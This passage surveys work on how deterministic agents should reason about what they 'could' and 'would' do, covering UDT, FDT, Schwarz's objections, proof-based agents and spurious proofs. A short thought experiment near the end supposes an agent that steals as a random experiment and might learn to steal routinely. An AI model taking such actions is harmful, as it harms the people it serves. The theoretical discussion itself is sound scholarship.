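The agent does not use X to rule out world-programs before it makes this comparison. To show why this matters, Dai used the counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) had posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Dai's version, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

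Dai's program gives the agent a starting balance of $100 and runs the world once for each side of the coin. If Omega predicts perfectly, the final balances are:

| Agent's output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT agent pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT refuse, while TDT's answer seems to be undefined. Omega doesn't have to be very good at predicting, because paying has the higher average payoff as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

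The answer depends on which worlds the agent includes. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet exactly one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only when the probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent. This is reasonable, since an agent's best policy ought to depend on whom it expects to meet, but it means UDT needs good starting probabilities.

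In a comment under the post, Dai arrived at nearly the same idea as Salamon's outline. An AI could work out what its creator would have written in a giant look-up table if the creator had had enough time and computing power to find the best output for every input, and return the entry for its own input, X. Dai wasn't sure how this rule was related to UDT.

Both versions leave the hardest step unexplained. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the distributions P_Y. In the counterfactual mugging, this subroutine has to examine Omega's prediction code and judge how its result would differ if S returned something else. That judgement is the "would" that Salamon wanted to reduce, and Dai doesn't explain how to make it.

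The gap can affect what the agent does. Dai later considered a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player can simulate the first exactly. If the second player's intuition subroutine runs the simulation, that player becomes certain of the first player's move, no longer sees any connection between that move and its own, and defects. The first player expects this and defects too. A less thorough subroutine might have led both to cooperate, but an agent running UDT as Dai had written it does not choose how its subroutine works.

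### The causal theorist's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares call their successor to TDT functional decision theory (FDT), and they give it nearly the same formula as CDT. CDT picks the action *a* with the highest expected payoff V after do(Act = *a*), where do(…) is Pearl's notation for surgery. FDT uses do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*), where P is the agent's probabilities, G its graph and x its observations. A new observation changes which variable an FDT agent sets, but doesn't fix the rest of the world. For this reason, one participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion involving Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, had thought of FDT as roughly "updateless CDT".

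In their most striking example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000, but sends the letter only after predicting that the victim will pay. Under CDT and EDT, a victim who has received the letter should pay. An FDT agent compares being someone who pays, who is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, with being someone who refuses, who loses $1,000,000 but only when the blackmailer predicts wrongly. It refuses if the blackmailer sends letters to fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who would refuse.

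The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed the paper for a journal that rejected it, calls such advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose the victim can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who will never return. FDT's reason for refusing is that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this victim has already received the threat, so not being blackmailed is no longer an option. The example is less damaging than it looks, because FDT's advice depends on the numbers. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the price is $1, then by the same calculation the victim should refuse only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse.

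Another of Schwarz's cases is harder for FDT. A man wonders whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. But his decision can't affect whether he was born, and people in his position who follow CDT have much better lives.

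Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases one counts. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better. FDT looks better only if one also counts the threats that its followers never receive, and Schwarz says that this answers the different question of which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime.

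That distinction is also the best defense of Salamon's argument, which was about an engineer from the start. Bob's designer wants to know what to build before Omega or a blackmailer has looked at Bob, and can accept Schwarz's view of what a person holding the letter should do. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* also distinguishes several possible goals for a decision theory, and links them to a contrast between theories of action and theories of policy. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation, arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it must be rational to act as though one had. Schwarz, who thinks the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to it, found no convincing argument for this, and admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

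Schwarz also suggests that the engineer could keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. This may be a good design for a world like ours, but it is less help to a designer who has been told only to maximise earnings, since the new desires would change what Bob is trying to do.

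Schwarz's technical complaint also applies to the engineer. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and as with Bob's flood, anything could follow. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that people can to some extent work out how others' predictions depend on them. They admit that they can't yet say how an agent should learn which things depend on its algorithm's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

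## Later work: logical counterfactuals and embedded agents

Eleven months after Salamon's post, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, proposed that an agent could handle impossible suppositions with ordinary mathematical proof. In this model the world is a program, world(), which runs another program, agent(), and returns a payoff. Both are deterministic. The agent can read the source code of both, so it is uncertain only about what it hasn't yet worked out. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

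agent() = A implies world() = U

and then returns the A that goes with the highest U it has found.

Newcomb's problem can be written in three lines of code. The first two fill the boxes, and the third adds up what the agent takes. Omega's prediction and the agent's choice are both calls to agent(), which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The agent can prove from these lines alone that returning 1 implies $1,000,000 and returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1.

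The second of these proofs starts from a false premise, since the agent doesn't return 2. An implication with a false premise is true whether or not its second half is true, which is how Bob could conclude that flooding the greenhouse would earn a million dollars. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because not every true statement is provable. Suppose it could prove both that returning 2 implies $1,000 and that returning 2 implies $2,000. From that contradiction it could prove that returning 2 implies any payoff, including one above $1,000,000, so it would return 2. But then the premise would be true, and arithmetic itself would be inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, therefore, an agent with enough room to continue its proofs finds only one payoff for each action. The agent can't use this argument to rule out its own alternatives, because it would first have to prove that its own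 proof system is consistent.

The method also lets the agent deduce which parts of the world depend on its choice, whereas in Salamon's scheme the designer had to decide where to operate on the graph. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) imagined an Omega that makes its prediction with a different program, which always gives the same output as the agent but needn't resemble it. A designer who marks only the agent's own action as the thing to vary has built an actions CSA, which takes both boxes. A proof-searching agent takes only one box if it can prove the two programs equivalent.

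Slepnev called the method completely impractical. It covers only the agent's own actions, and an agent that reasoned about a second agent this way would "fail miserably".

A comment under the post bears on Salamon's third puzzle piece, the question of what useful property a chess player's "woulds" have and random numbers lack. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent relies on a subroutine that gives probabilities instead of proofs. The subroutine assigns 99 per cent probability to the claims that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. If "would" means logical implication, accuracy can't be the useful property, since these "woulds" are accurate and still lead the agent to a payoff 995 lower than it could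 have had.

### Spurious proofs

Slepnev's first agent is safe partly because it keeps searching after it has found a payoff for each action. An agent that acts on the first suitable proof can go badly wrong. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out in full in *Embedded Agency* (2018). An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff, that taking the $10 leads to another, and that the first payoff is higher. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

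No such proof ought to exist. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

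1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and more thinking will not correct the mistake. The proof is spurious in that taking the $10 bill "leads to" $0 only because the agent does not take it.

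Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that looked for short proofs first, and treated the two bills alike, would quickly find the sensible payoffs and take the $10. But this works only because the sensible proof happens to be short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers adding a long computation to the part of the world that pays 10. The sensible proof then has to include the computation, while the spurious one can leave it out and stay about as short as before. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and concludes that it isn't enough for Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" to give only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead an agent to choose any action at all.

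### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev had by then published a repair, worked out with Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent uses a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and takes three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that S proves it implies.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

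Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. The agent never has to carry it out if S is sound, meaning that S proves nothing false. If S proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the first step would make the agent take it, and S would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore contains no such proof about any action. This also removes the spurious payoffs. If S proved that taking the $10 implies $0, it could combine this with the easy proof that taking the $10 implies $10 and conclude that the agent doesn't take the $10, which a sound system can't prove.

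In the comments on Salamon's post, Yudkowsky had warned against agents that do whatever they predict they will do. This agent would do the opposite of any prediction it proved about its own action, so its proof system never produces one.

This agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can do what no computer can: tell whether any given program will ever stop, and so whether any given proof exists. Slepnev accepted the oracle because the earlier agent's maximum proof length was an arbitrary number that nothing in the world-program determined. The second step can also fail, since S may prove no payoff for some action. Slepnev conceded that this often happens in games where the players are not in symmetrical positions.

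Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found that the trick is hard to avoid. For a simple class of agents that know the order in which they look for proofs, only one search order guarantees the best action. It starts, for every action, with the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action implies the highest payoff, and it would act on that proof. Benson-Tilsen finds the strategy unappealing, since the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, or how to extend it to agents that reason with probabilities.

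Even so, this is the closest the literature comes to what Salamon asked for. It defines "could" as a list of the agent's possible outputs and "would" as whatever S proves will follow, and neither definition uses the concept it defines. It also comes with a statement of what it achieves, the best payoff that S can prove. The procedure can't be implemented in circuits, because nobody can build the oracle it needs.

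### Two questions, one set aside

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) ask which actions are available to a deterministic agent, and what "would happen" if it took each of them. They note that the first question can be hard when the line between agent and environment is blurry. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A designer would be unlikely to list this as an available action. Soares and Fallenstein then set this question aside, assume a list of actions, and ask only about "would".

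Their first argument against EDT is that it can require dividing by zero. EDT relies on the probability of an outcome B given an action A, which is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent models a deterministic world accurately enough, P(A) is zero for every action it won't take, so the fraction is undefined.

Adding some randomness makes the fraction defined but not sensible. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset. The best action therefore looks expensive, and the agent may stick with the poor one. The calculation treats the damage as an effect of the action, when it is a possible cause.

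Soares and Fallenstein add a case in which EDT loses a lot of money. A trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher asks the program for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT pays. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

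Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT requires somebody to draw the causal graph with the agent's action as a single variable. A detailed model of a computer contains transistors but no such variable. The designer can ignore the transistors, but then the model may leave out things that matter. If some actions take more computation than others, choosing one of them might make the machine overheat, and a graph without the hardware can't easily show this. Salamon had used heat to argue that how an agent computes can affect what it earns. In this example, the agent's own "woulds" miss that effect. Soares and Fallenstein think a better graph could probably represent it, but they don't know how to construct one.

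Soares and Fallenstein also found a flaw in proof-based decision-making that playing chicken doesn't repair. Their version of the procedure checks the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one. This works when an agent applies it to itself, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gives, but it can fail when applied to another program. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) applies it to a program that always returns Low, where High pays 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove that returning Med implies a payoff of 3. If it considers Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action. In the 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, a question close to Barta's about the pebble.

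This limitation matters for Salamon's argument, in which the designer has a "would" first and passes it on to Bob. Bob can use the proof-based "would" to get sensible answers about himself, but the designer can't use it to judge a finished Bob whose choice is already provable.

Being able to prove more can even be a disadvantage. In a game that Slepnev devised, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the agent will foresee any choice, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

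Philosophers call statements with impossible "if" clauses counterpossibles. Some seem reasonable. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people can work out how internet security would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The reasoning would still look right if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. Logicians still study counterpossibles, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to a literature that goes back to Stalnaker's theory of conditionals.

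### The neglected "could"

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) takes up the question that Soares and Fallenstein left out. Someone who falls from a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think, but whether a hiker turns left or right at a junction depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Schwarz proposes that, in the sense that matters for decision theory, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Like Yudkowsky's account of "could", the proposal is compatible with determinism but relies on an unexplained "would".

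Most of the paper concerns the further difficulty of how to describe the options. Suppose a walker finds a blueberry bush but thinks the berries might be poisonous tutsan berries. The walker can eat a blueberry, but "eat a blueberry" would be a bad option to list. Its expected payoff leaves out the risk of poison, so it might rank highest even if the walker were fairly sure the berries were poisonous. An option should therefore contain no information the agent lacks. But the options must also be specific enough to tell the available acts apart, and these demands conflict. An experienced marksman, for example, chooses among thousands of slightly different ways to hold a rifle and couldn't describe any of them precisely.

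Schwarz answers by giving the agent a set of "virtual" options that do not describe anything, one for each decision it can make. These are much like the bare labels a_1, a_2, ..., a_n in Salamon's definition of a CSA. Schwarz gives a good reason to keep the labels bare, but a designer still has to connect each one to a movement of the machine and work out what that movement would lead to.

### Agents inside their worlds

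*Embedded Agency* restates the difficulty through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that turns button presses into pictures, so he can compare what different presses would do. He doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in real life and is part of the world she wants to improve. The one action she takes is just another fact about that world, so she faces Salamon's puzzle about what it means to choose. Chess programs are in Alexei's position, which is why chess made "would" look easy to some of Salamon's commenters.

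Demski and Garrabrant consider the suggestion that a real agent is never certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. They reply that an agent 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that 95 per cent case. The cosmic-ray example also shows that uncertainty can define a "would" without making it reasonable.

A more promising method is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. For example, the agent could take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, a method related to playing chicken. Over many similar decisions, the agent would build records like the ones Bob's designer has for the greenhouse.

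These records can still mislead. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment may be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may not bother to punish a single anomaly. An agent that learned from this to steal routinely would not get the job. The experiment shows what happens when the agent steals unpredictably, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it were the sort of agent that steals. Salamon's innards and algorithm-output CSAs were attempts to compute the latter.

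Demski and Garrabrant also explain why the right answers seem obvious to anyone reading the problems. A reader can imagine putting different agents into the problem because the reader has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where any agent could go. Making that division is most of the work of solving the problem. Salamon's designer, who stands outside Bob and can compare different machines before building one, has the same advantage, but Bob can't view himself from outside.

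People, meanwhile, take the $10 without difficulty. Someone who thinks hard about taking the $5 might predict something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but would still see that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands. Salamon warned about cargo cult "coulds" and "woulds" because she suspected the same thing.

### Agents that predict themselves

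Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, build on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. The agents in this paper instead hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent predicts its own next action the same way it predicts what it will see.

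This links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. If two agents come from the same base model, a universe in which they behave alike takes less information to describe than one in which they differ, and the agent starts with more confidence in simpler universes. Its own choice is then evidence about what the other agent will do. Meulemans and colleagues therefore have the agent reason according to EDT, and it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy.

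When the agent expects not to take an action, what "would" happen is what it believes given that it takes the action. This avoids the division by zero as long as the action keeps some probability, which it presumably does because the agent's initial beliefs cover every computable universe. But the cosmic-ray problem seems to remain. An agent that is nearly certain it will take the $10 must evaluate the $5 by considering the universes in which it takes the $5, and in many of these it may have malfunctioned.

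Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions converge to the truth, provided the true universe is among those it considers. This guarantee applies only to what happens, since an action the agent never takes produces no data to correct a mistaken forecast. The framework supplies a number for every "would", and good reason to trust that number for actions the agent takes, but apparently not for the others.

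### Who cited Salamon

The clearest evidence of Salamon's influence is in the prior work section of *Controlling Constant Programs*, where Nesov cites a post by Salamon as the description of the problem of finding the right counterfactual structure, and presents UDT and Slepnev's algorithm as later steps on that problem. A 2011 LessWrong post about minds made up of several parallel agents also links to the post of 2 September and borrows the term CSA.

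After that, there is little written evidence of Salamon's influence. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev credits only Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen does not list Salamon among the references, and neither the argument of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* nor the discussion of decision theory in *Embedded Agency* mentions the 2009 posts. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the institute where Salamon had written the posts, so they may have heard the question in conversation, but the texts show only that they were asking the same question.

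Others seem to have arrived at the problem independently. A later forum post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, asks in what sense a deterministic algorithm "could" have chosen otherwise, and answers that no general method can predict what an arbitrary algorithm will choose. A commenter objected that the choices of many particular algorithms can still be predicted, even though no method works for all of them. The LEFT and RIGHT program is one of these predictable algorithms. The author no longer endorsed the post by the time it appeared.
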